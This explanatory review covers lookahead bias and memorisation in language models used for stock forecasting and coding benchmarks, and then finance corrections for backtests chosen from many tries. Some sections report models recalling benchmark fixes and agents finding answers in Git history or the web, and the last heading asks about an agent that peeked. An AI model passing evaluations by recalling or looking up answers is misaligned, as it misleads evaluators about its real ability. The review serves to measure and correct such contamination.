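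A model that cannot identify the company in a headline should be unable to recall what happened next. Glasserman and Lin replaced company names, and identifying products such as the iPhone, with "Blahblahblah". They compared the average daily return on the original and altered headlines for a strategy that buys shares on good news and bets against them on bad news. The returns below are in hundredths of a percentage point.

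| Headlines | Original | Anonymised | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, before the cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web, after the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Hiding company names improved GPT-3.5's results in the period covered by its training data, although removing lookahead bias should have worsened them. Glasserman and Lin infer that the names hurt results by distracting the model more than they helped through lookahead. For instance, when Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan, GPT-3.5 classified the news as bad for Allergan with its name visible and good with the name hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have remembered the collapse, which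 was the wrong information for a one-day trade.

The difference between the two versions therefore combines both effects, and a difference of zero would not show that a model has no lookahead bias. Anonymisation may also be incomplete, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could reconstruct masked names and dates from very little context.

### Subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove recalled outcomes while the model is making its forecast. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data for the decision. The other omits the data and has wording chosen to bring out whatever the model remembers about the company and date. FinCAD then combines the scores that the model gives each possible next word (its logits):

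adjusted score = (1 + *α*) × score with data − *α* × score from memory.

Suppose "buy" beats "sell" by 1 point with the data but by 3 points from memory alone. With *α* = 1, the adjusted margin is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the model's answer changes to "sell". This happens even though the data support buying, because they support it less strongly than memory does.

The strength *α* varies by company and date. It rises when the model is more confident about a date than it usually is about that company, and when its confidence varies a lot between dates. If a model always predicts that Nvidia will rise, this may only reflect a general bias in favor of the company, which FinCAD is meant to leave in place.

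Li and colleagues tested FinCAD on five famous technology companies. It reduced Qwen2.5-14B's average return for 2010 to 2020 by 45%. For Nvidia, an initial $100,000 grew to $237,000 with FinCAD, compared with $1,089,000 without it. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, FinCAD left the results for three companies unchanged and slightly improved the other two.

The fall in returns is not clear evidence that FinCAD removed an unfair advantage. Without FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B had already done worse than buying and holding on all five shares, so memory had not helped it beat the market. Because these shares rose enormously over the decade, anything that made a model hold less of them would have lowered its return. The changes in 2025 are small partly because *α* falls to zero by design when the model is less confident than usual.

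Li and colleagues also ranked 11 models by Sharpe ratio and compared the ranking for 2010 to 2020 with the one for 2025. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. The average correlation was 0.78 without any adjustment, 0.85 with FinCAD, 0.55 with anonymisation, and 0.48 with a stronger instruction to ignore later events. This is better evidence because the models could not have remembered the 2025 results, but FinCAD's improvement is small and is based on only 11 models and a single year.

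### What models remember about coding tasks

The closest equivalent in code to the date-only question is to ask for an answer while withholding what the model needs to work it out. *Reveree* (2026) did this with hacking challenges in which the solver must extract a secret string from a program. Claude Opus 4.7, given only the description, produced the exact string for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a public competition. No model produced any of the strings for a different set of challenges. Since a long secret string is nearly impossible to guess, an exact match is strong evidence that the model remembered it.

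*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) gave two Claude models the text of an issue and asked which files the developers had changed to fix it. The models could not see the code or a list of files. The table shows how often the models named every changed file.

| Source of the issues | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 63% |
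| BeetleBox, another set of Python issues | 12% | 12% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 19% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 8% |

A gap this large is hard to explain without memory, though it does not show what the models remembered. SWE-bench Verified draws on a few famous projects, such as the web framework Django, and a model that knows their layout can often guess where a bug is. Issues also differ in how many files their fixes changed and how clearly the issue text points to those files. Prathifkumar and colleagues did not match the issues on these features.

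Agents also sometimes reproduce whole programs. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to rebuild public projects from a specification, then measures what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code also occur in the original (a token is a word or symbol, or part of one). The share exceeded 75% on 13 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and on 10 for Claude Opus 5, but never exceeded 50% for eight other models. Common programming patterns cannot easily explain an overlap that large. However, downloading the code could produce the same overlap as remembering it, so this measure identifies recall only in a sealed run.

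### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One problem was faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59% of the 138 had serious faults, such as tests that require a function name the issue never mentions. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, an honest score could not exceed about 84%.

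The other reason was memorization. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds, varying its approach to draw out details. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini recited a Django fix, including its line numbers, when asked for it by the task's identifier. OpenAI does not report how often the models did this. GPT-5 had access to the official fix while asking, so it could have given answers away, but in the strongest cases a separate judge checked that it had not revealed too much.

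Memory, like looking up the answer, helps most when the instructions are incomplete. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorization and no complete fixes recalled from memory. But switching to SWE-Bench Pro increases exposure to another leak, because Luo and colleagues found most of the violations in their study there, mainly through fixes left in Git history.

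### Renaming a codebase

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied anonymisation to code. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some code near the bug without changing its behaviour. A translation layer restored the original names in the agent's commands, so the usual tests could grade its work.

| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised |
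|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks with the strongest signs of memory | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, lowering them by between 6.0 and 7.4 points for the three models tested on renaming alone. But meaningful names help anyone who reads code. In Chen and colleagues' example, Django's `QuerySet`, a set of results from a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`, which would confuse even a programmer who had never seen Django.

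The last row is meant to rule this out. GPT-5.4-mini could not have remembered those tasks, and the disguise did not lower its score. However, it solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. Losing about a quarter of its passes, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, would mean four or five fewer solved tasks here, and ordinary variation between runs could hide a loss that small. The number of actions is more informative. The disguise made the agent take 76% more actions on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones, so the agent evidently relied on familiar names in the old projects.

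The disguise measures familiarity with a project, which may or may not include memory of the fix. A programmer who has used Django for years also finds bugs faster under the usual names, and nobody would call this cheating.

### Older and newer tasks

Comparing scores on older and newer tasks seems more direct. *SWE-rebench* continually collects new issues and marks a result as possibly contaminated if any issue used predates the model's release. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over five runs.

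| Model | SWE-bench Verified | January 2025 | March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | not given | 31.1% | 26.7% |

All four models with a score on SWE-bench Verified did worse on the newer tasks in *SWE-rebench*. Memory of the older fixes could explain the drop, but so could a difference in task quality. People checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while *SWE-rebench* relies on automatic checks and warns that some of its tasks may be unclear or impossible. Every current agent finished training after developers published the fixes in SWE-bench, so nobody can measure how hard those tasks are for an agent that could not have seen the fixes.

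The two groups of newer tasks allow a fairer comparison. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and the December version of DeepSeek-V3 came out before 2025, so neither group could have been in their training data. They did 1 to 3 points better on the March–April tasks, which suggests that those were slightly easier. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and did 4.4 points worse on them. Recall would produce this pattern if GPT-4.1's training data reached into January, but its release date does not establish that. The other models released in March or later showed no comparable drop, so GPT-4.1's may also be chance.

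### Separating recall from lookup by date

A memorised answer can help only if it was public before the model's training ended. A run-time leak can help if the answer is public on the day of the run and the agent can reach it. Recall and lookup therefore produce different patterns of success depending on when the answers became public.

Suppose an agent can solve half of all tasks by itself. It remembers the fix for 20% of tasks that had a public fix before its cutoff, and in an open environment it can find 40% of all published fixes. If these chances are independent, its scores would be:

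| When the fix became public | Sealed run | Open run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training cutoff | 60% | 76% |
| After the cutoff but before the run | 50% | 70% |
| Not yet public | 50% | 50% |

The 10-point drop in the sealed column measures recall. The 20-point difference between the two environments on tasks from after the cutoff measures lookup. In the open environment, the drop at the cutoff is only 6 points, because the agent can look up some of the fixes it would otherwise have remembered. An auditor who compared older and newer tasks without sealing the environment would therefore underestimate recall. None of the coding studies above varied both the age of the tasks and access to the fix.

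Dates can also help identify where an agent looked up an answer. Git history contains only what existed when the benchmark's builders copied the project, while the web can include material posted up to the day of the run. If an agent's advantage stops at the copying date, Git history is the more likely source.

The auditor can avoid comparing different tasks by changing one date at a time. To detect lookup, the auditor could run the same model on a bug before and after developers publish the fix. The model's memory is the same in both runs, so an improvement beyond chance would have to come from something newly available. To detect recall, they could run models with different training cutoffs on the same sealed tasks. A newer model may be better overall, but if it is recalling fixes, it should improve most on tasks whose fixes appeared between the two cutoffs.

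The March version of DeepSeek-V3 shows why this extra comparison matters. It beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but did no better on the tasks from March and April. More exposure to SWE-bench or training that suited its particular kind of task could explain the difference.

### What blurs the pattern

Newer tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Benchmark builders may choose more difficult problems as agents improve, or have less time to repair faulty tests. A model that could not have seen the older or newer tasks can reveal a difference in difficulty, as the older models do for *SWE-rebench*, but only if it can solve enough tasks for a useful comparison.

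Training cutoffs are not sharp. Articles about an event keep appearing for months, so a model has usually read less about the weeks just before its cutoff than about earlier years. A developer may also add newer material in later stages of training. Parts of a fix can become public before the fix itself, for example in a developer discussion, and a benchmark can republish an old fix years later. An auditor should therefore expect recall to fade over some months and exclude tasks from around the stated cutoff. Private tasks avoid the problem as long as nobody publishes their solutions.

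Tests such as Lookahead Propensity also need the probabilities behind an answer. Gao and colleagues write that the major commercial services provide them, but many providers do not, and FinCAD needs even fuller access. If a service returns only text, the auditor can estimate the probabilities less precisely by asking the date-only question many times and counting the answers. If a model answers "unknown" 100 times in a row, its Lookahead Propensity could still be as high as 0.03, above the average Gao and colleagues found for conference calls.

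## How does finance discount a result chosen from many tries?

A backtest can mislead if it was only the luckiest of many, even when its data are correctly dated and its model has no memory of the period tested. Finance corrects for this using what is known about the search that produced the backtest.

### How good the luckiest strategy looks

Suppose an analyst tests 100 strategies that have no skill. Their results differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution. On average, the best will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single strategy would do that well less than 1% of the time.

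Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best of *N* independent results, measured in standard deviations above the mean:

E[max] ≈ (1 − *γ*) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*)).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*, *e* is about 2.718, and *γ* is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

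The formula comes from two levels. The first, *a* = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*), is the level that one result in *N* exceeds on average. All *N* results stay below it with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, which approaches 1/*e*, or 37%, as *N* grows. The second, *b* = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*)), is slightly higher, and all *N* results stay below it about 69% of the time. For large *N*, the distribution of the best result approaches a Gumbel distribution, and the two levels determine its position and width. Its mean lies a fraction *γ* of the way from *a* to *b*, at *a* + *γ*(*b* − *a*), which is the formula above. With 100 tries, *a* is 2.33, *b* is 2.68 and the mean is 2.53.

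To turn this into a Sharpe ratio, the analyst needs to know how much Sharpe ratios vary by chance. Over *y* years, the annualized Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill has a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*, whether calculated from daily or monthly returns. The table shows the highest Sharpe ratio to expect from luck alone.

| Independent tries | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
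| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

The first few tries do most of the damage. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 raises the expected best by only about half.

Bailey and colleagues also use the formula in reverse to find how long a backtest should be for a given number of tries. With five years of data, they advise trying no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy, because more would "almost" guarantee a Sharpe ratio of 1 from a strategy without skill. That wording is too strong, because the formula gives an average, and the best of 45 such strategies reaches 1 only about 44% of the time. That is still far too often for a Sharpe ratio of 1 to count as evidence of skill.

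Real searches rarely consist of independent tries. In one example, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which gave 8,800 combinations. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero. But the best of 8,800 independent tries would have had a ratio of about 1.92. It would take only about 100 independent tries to produce a best of 1.27. The difference arises because many of the combinations were nearly the same. For example, a rule that buys on the 11th day of the month and holds for four days earns nearly the same as one that holds for five. The figure of 100 is rough because it comes from a single random series,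 but it shows how far the number of tries can overstate the amount of searching.

### Resampling the whole search

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, found a way to account for this overlap without estimating how many tries were independent. His method repeats the whole contest on artificial histories in which no candidate has any true advantage:

1. Compute each candidate's average advantage over a benchmark, such as holding cash, and record the largest.
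2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, until it is equally long. Use the same days for every candidate.
3. Compute each candidate's average advantage in the artificial history, subtract its average in the real one, and record the largest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times.
5. The *p*-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest difference exceeds the best real result from step 1.

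The subtraction in step 3 sets every candidate's true advantage to zero, so the recorded maxima show how well the best candidate does by luck alone. Drawing blocks preserves the links between neighbouring days, and using the same days for every candidate preserves the correlations between candidates. Two nearly identical rules therefore do about equally well in every artificial history, so adding the second hardly changes the maximum.

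White tested the Reality Check on forecasts of daily returns for the S&P 500 from June 1991 to May 1994. He built 3,654 models, one for each set of three indicators from a list of 29 that included recent price changes. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a forecast based only on the average past return. Tested as if it had been the only model, it had a *p*-value of 0.0036. The Reality Check raised this to 0.20, meaning a search of this size would find a model that good by luck about one time in five.

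The method also suits a search shared by several people, because nobody has to reveal the returns of earlier candidates. To add a candidate, a researcher needs only the best result so far in the real history and in each artificial one, along with the days that make up each artificial history.

*A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (Hansen, 2005) corrects a weakness in how the Reality Check treats bad candidates. Suppose one strategy loses 20% a year and its returns vary widely. Step 3 in effect adds the 20% back, so this strategy can set the maximum in many artificial histories, even though it had no realistic chance of performing best on the real data. Enough such strategies can make a good one's result look like luck, and anyone who wants to discredit that result can add them on purpose.

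Hansen's test makes two changes. It divides each candidate's advantage by its standard error, so that volatile strategies do not dominate. It also keeps a candidate's losses in the artificial histories if its average is more than √(2 ln ln *n*) standard errors below the benchmark, where *n* is the number of periods, so such a candidate seldom sets the maximum. For ten years of daily data, this cutoff is about two standard errors.

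### A century of trading rules

*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) applied the Reality Check to technical trading rules, which buy and sell on patterns in past prices or trading volume. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had earlier found that all 26 rules they examined beat holding cash over 90 years of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies. But those were rules that traders still talked about. Investors had tried many more over the century and forgotten the ones that failed, so even a researcher who tested only one famous rule could be reporting the best of many that other people had tried.

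Sullivan and colleagues therefore reconstructed the wider search with 7,846 trading rules of kinds that investors knew about for much of the period. The best rule bought the index when it was above its five-day average and bet against it otherwise. It earned 17.2% a year from 1897 to 1996, while holding the index earned 4.3% before dividends. Its *p*-value stayed below 0.002 after the correction, so a result chosen from a large search can still pass the Reality Check.

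The results for S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996 were very different:

| How the best rule was chosen | *p*-value as a single test | *p*-value after the Reality Check |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Highest Sharpe ratio | below 0.002 | 0.99 |

The rule with the highest average return made almost 10% a year. Tested on its own, it would have passed the usual 5% significance test, but a search through 7,846 worthless rules would find one at least that good about 90% of the time.

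The five-day rule also stopped working. It was the best rule at the end of 1986, but over the next ten years it earned only 2.8% a year on the Dow, with a *p*-value of 0.32. Sullivan and colleagues think that markets may have become more efficient as trading got cheaper. They also consider whether investors had tried rules outside the set of 7,846. Omitting such rules would make the corrected *p*-value too small only if they did no better than the best rule in the set and behaved differently from the rules already in it.

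Another possible explanation is that nobody could have earned the 17.2%. The backtest made each trade at the closing price that triggered it, and some closing prices in the index may have been out of date. When the researchers delayed every trade by a day, the best average return fell to 7.8%. That return was still significant, but the best Sharpe ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.34 and its corrected *p*-value rose to 0.26. Resampling could not have revealed the problem, because the artificial histories consist of the same prices. The rule also made about 63 trades a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have wiped out its profit. Trading probably cost more than that in the early decades.

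### Stricter thresholds for each test

The Reality Check needs every candidate's returns. If only the *p*-values are available, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which multiplies each one by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result needs a *p*-value of 0.0005 or less to pass at the 5% level, a *t*-statistic of about 3.5. This limits the chance of even one false discovery to 5%, however the tests are related.

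The drawback of the Bonferroni correction is that it ignores any overlap between the tests. For White's best model, it gives a *p*-value of 3,654 × 0.0036 ≈ 13, which an analyst would report as 1, while the Reality Check gave 0.20. Sullivan and colleagues had the same problem with the Dow from 1962 to 1986, where the Bonferroni upper bound on the *p*-value was 1 and resampling gave about 0.05.

An analyst who wants a list of promising strategies may accept a few mistakes on it. The false discovery rate is the expected share of the accepted results that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg published a simple way to control it in 1995. The analyst sorts the *N* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

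*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ *qk*/*N*,

and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. Here *k* is the position in the sorted list and *q* is the false discovery rate that the analyst will tolerate. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated ones, and a stricter version covers the rest.

Suppose ten tests give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.90. Without correction, six pass at 5%. Bonferroni lowers the limit to 0.005, and only the smallest passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with *q* = 5% multiplies 0.005 by each *p*-value's rank to get its limit. The fifth, 0.024, is below its limit of 0.025, but the sixth, 0.041, is above its limit of 0.030, and the rest are also above theirs, so the procedure accepts five.

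Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, applied both kinds of correction to more than 300 published factors, characteristics that supposedly explain why some shares earn more than others, and also allowed for unpublished tests. They concluded that a new factor should have a *t*-statistic above 3, because the usual threshold of 2 was, according to the teaching text *Backtesting and Validation*, too lenient for so many factors.

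To illustrate the benefit and drawback of the higher threshold, suppose researchers test 1,000 factors. Of these, 900 are worthless and 100 are real, and the real ones have *t*-statistics that average 3.

| Threshold | Worthless factors that pass | Real factors that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 84 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 50 | 5% |

The stricter threshold removes nearly all the false discoveries, but also about 40% of the real ones that would otherwise have passed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the factors are real, which nobody knows.

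### How much published evidence is false?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false, and *The Dangers of Backtesting* repeats this claim. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) seemed to confirm it in *Replicating Anomalies*. When they rebuilt 452 published patterns in share returns with less weight on the smallest companies, 65% failed even the old t-statistic threshold of about 2. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these results with a 2023 study by Jensen and colleagues, which found that most factors do replicate once researchers pool the evidence properly.

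Chen and Zimmermann (2022) are more optimistic in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*. They estimate that publication bias accounts for only 10% to 15% of the average published return, and that fewer than 10% of the findings are false. In their view, the pessimists mistake findings that miss a high threshold for false ones. In the made-up example above, half of the real factors (50) fail to reach 3, and it would be wrong to call them false.

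Their best evidence is that many published *t*-statistics are far above 2. If every published factor had passed by luck, most would be only slightly above 2. Among worthless factors with a *t*-statistic beyond 2 in either direction, only about 6% would be beyond 3 and about one in 700 beyond 4. It takes 22 independent tries on average to reach 2 by luck, about 370 to reach 3, and nearly 16,000 to reach 4. Some research groups can run that many backtests in an afternoon, but it is hard to believe that hundreds of older papers each relied on a search that large.

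This argument is convincing, but it assumes that researchers computed the published statistics correctly. A data error or a leak can produce a large *t*-statistic without any search. The argument also concerns whether a pattern existed in the data, not whether investors could profit from it. Chen and Zimmermann report that returns are 30% to 50% weaker when researchers form the portfolios in other ways, and they attribute part of this to shares that are hard to trade. Hou, Xue and Zhang's result fits that explanation, since they gave such shares less weight. Both sides could therefore be right, because most of the published patterns may be real while a large fraction may be worth little to someone investing a large sum. The decline in returns after publication is a separate test of the same literature.

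Either way, the *t* > 3 rule still holds as advice about new claims. Older factors with *t*-statistics of 4 or 5 provide little evidence about a new factor that a computer picked from thousands of candidates.

### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

Many investors care about one strategy and have a record of the search that found it. For this case, *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) presents a measure that corrects for the number of tries and for returns that are not normally distributed, such as those of a strategy that makes small gains for years and then suddenly loses a lot.

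The measure compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio with the best one that luck would be expected to produce in the same search:

SR₀ = √*V* [(1 − *γ*) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃ SR + ¼(*g*₄ − 1) SR²) )

The symbols are:

- SR, the Sharpe ratio of the chosen strategy per period, so per day for daily returns;
- SR₀, the expected best of the search if no candidate had any skill;
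- *N*, the number of tries, and *V*, the variance of their Sharpe ratios;
- *T*, the number of returns;
- *g*₃, the skewness of the returns, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains;
- *g*₄, their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are common; and
- Φ, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026), a language model proposed trading strategies for large US companies, and the software recorded 102 trials on data from 2017 to 2021. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69. For 102 tries, the formula for SR₀ puts the threshold at 2.54 standard deviations. Gencay reports a threshold of 1.21, so the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios must have been about 0.48.

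Dividing by √252 converts the two ratios to daily values of 0.1065 and 0.0762. Five years contain about 1,260 daily returns, so the numerator is (0.1065 − 0.0762) × √1,259 ≈ 1.07. For normal returns, the denominator is 1.003. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is then Φ(1.07) ≈ 0.86, which matches Gencay's figure and is below the usual requirement of 0.95. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, it would have been 0.84, so the correction for non-normal returns matters little in daily data with a ratio of this size.

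The number of tries matters much more. The next table repeats the calculation with other values of *N* and the same standard deviation of 0.48.

| Tries counted | Threshold (annual) | Deflated Sharpe Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 22 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 102 | 1.21 | 0.86 |

An analyst who admitted to only ten of the 102 tries would pass easily. Leaving out the worst strategies would make passing even easier, because it would also reduce *V*. This is why the trial ledger has to be complete, and why Bailey and colleagues compare hiding the number of tries to fraud. Even an honest analyst may not know the number. *The Dangers of Backtesting* points out that only an expert can produce a flawless backtest, and an expert has already run many backtests on the same history. To deal with this, Dehkordi and colleagues logged every variant from the first analysis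 onwards and used the count to set the threshold.

Even with a complete ledger, the result depends on how the tries are counted, as the row for 22 tries shows. The 102 trials used only 22 distinct combinations of inputs, and many differed only in their settings. Counting each combination once would put the strategy just above 0.95, while counting every trial leaves it well below. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent tries from the correlations between their returns. There are several ways to do this, and an analyst who picks one after seeing the results has made another undisclosed choice.

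A Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.86 is one minus a *p*-value. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were 1.21, it would have shown 1.69 or more about 14% of the time. *Backtesting and Validation* describes the measure as a probability of genuine skill, adjusted for selection, but that probability also depends on how common skilled strategies are.

The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is also a stricter test than it looks. It requires good evidence that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is higher than the best ratio expected by luck from strategies with no skill, so a strategy can fail and still have some skill. A test of whether luck alone could explain the winner would have accepted this one, because the best of 102 independent strategies with no skill and the same spread of 0.48 would reach 1.69 only about 2% of the time. The formula also assumes that the candidates would earn a Sharpe ratio of zero on average.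 Most of the candidates in this search lost money, so a lucky winner would have started from a lower average and the threshold of 1.21 may be too high.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The Deflated Sharpe Ratio judges the winner. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, judge the way an analyst chose it. They count a choice as overfitted if the strategy that did best on one part of the data does worse than the median candidate on the rest. Their procedure needs only the returns of all the candidates:

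1. Put the returns in a table with one column for each of the *N* candidates and one row for each period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Take half of the blocks for selection and keep the other half for testing.
4. Find the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection half, and its rank in the test half, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best.
5. Divide the rank by *N* + 1 to get *w*, and compute the logit, ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)). It is negative if the candidate ranked below the median.
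6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every way of choosing half of the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of negative logits.

Suppose an analyst has three strategies and four blocks of data. This example ranks the strategies by total return, in percent, instead of the Sharpe ratio to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
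| A | 5 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks.

| Blocks for selection | Winner there | Test results for A, B, C | Winner's place in the test | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A (7) | −3, 4, 6 | Last | −1.10 |
| 1 and 3 | C (4) | 2, 5, 0 | Last | −1.10 |
| 1 and 4 | A (5) | −1, 5, 4 | Last | −1.10 |
| 2 and 3 | B (5) | 5, 3, 0 | Middle | 0 |
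| 2 and 4 | B (5) | 2, 3, 4 | Middle | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | C (6) | 7, 4, −2 | Last | −1.10 |

The winner came last in four of the six tests, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 4/6, or 67%. A and C each had one very good block, and choosing either because of that block led to a poor result elsewhere. Gencay also counts a logit of zero, where the winner lands exactly on the median, as overfitting, which would raise the figure to 100%. A real application needs more than three strategies, and with dozens the winner seldom lands exactly on the median, so this choice hardly matters.

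In this example, an analyst who used all four blocks would choose B, which has the highest total and never came last in one half of the data after winning in the other. The 67% describes how well picking the winner works with only half of the data, so B may be better than it suggests. Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend using twice as much data for the test as the analyst would use to choose a strategy.

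"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" usually divides the data into 16 blocks, which can be split into two halves of eight in 12,870 ways. In one of its demonstrations, the strategy that did best in the selection half always had a Sharpe ratio between 1 and 3 there, but it lost money in 78% of the test halves, and the probability of overfitting was 74%. The paper suggests rejecting a strategy if that probability is above 5%.

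The procedure makes no assumption about how returns are distributed and needs no formula for the number of tries. It does need every candidate's returns, so an incomplete ledger distorts its results too. Long-lasting market conditions can also distort them, because neighbouring blocks placed in different halves are then not really separate tests.

Its main weakness is that it uses only ranks. If every candidate loses money, the one that loses least can still rank first in every split. In the search that Gencay recorded, the probability of overfitting was only 0.01, yet the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 over the next four years. It had kept its lead over candidates that mostly lost money. An analyst could get a low probability of overfitting for almost any mediocre strategy by adding enough candidates that perform much worse. The probability can also be misleadingly high. If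 all the candidates are equally good, the winner will fall below the median about half the time, although choosing it does no harm.

### Short records prove little

All of these corrections raise the amount of evidence that a strategy needs, and most backtests had little to start with. The *t*-statistic of a Sharpe ratio is roughly

*t* ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years.

A true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is higher than the US stock market's over many periods. A strategy with that ratio needs (2/0.6)² ≈ 11 years to reach an expected *t*-statistic of 2. Even then, it has only a 50% chance of passing, since its measured ratio will be below 0.6 about half the time. The next table shows the number of years needed for a 50% and an 80% chance.

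| True Sharpe ratio | *t* above 2, 50% chance | *t* above 2, 80% chance | *t* above 3, 50% chance | *t* above 3, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 | 25 | 41 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Gencay tested a well-known strategy that buys funds whose prices have been rising. It gained 55% over nine years with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, which gives a *t*-statistic of only about 1.5. Failing a test on a record this short is therefore weak evidence against a strategy. Making a profit is also weak evidence for one, since a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the same period.

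Switching from monthly to daily returns does not help much, because the formula depends on the number of years. A higher annual Sharpe ratio does help, and a firm can get one by making many independent bets. A high-frequency trading firm with a true ratio of 6 would reach an expected *t*-statistic of 2 in about six weeks.

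## Do corrections for many tries catch an agent that peeked?

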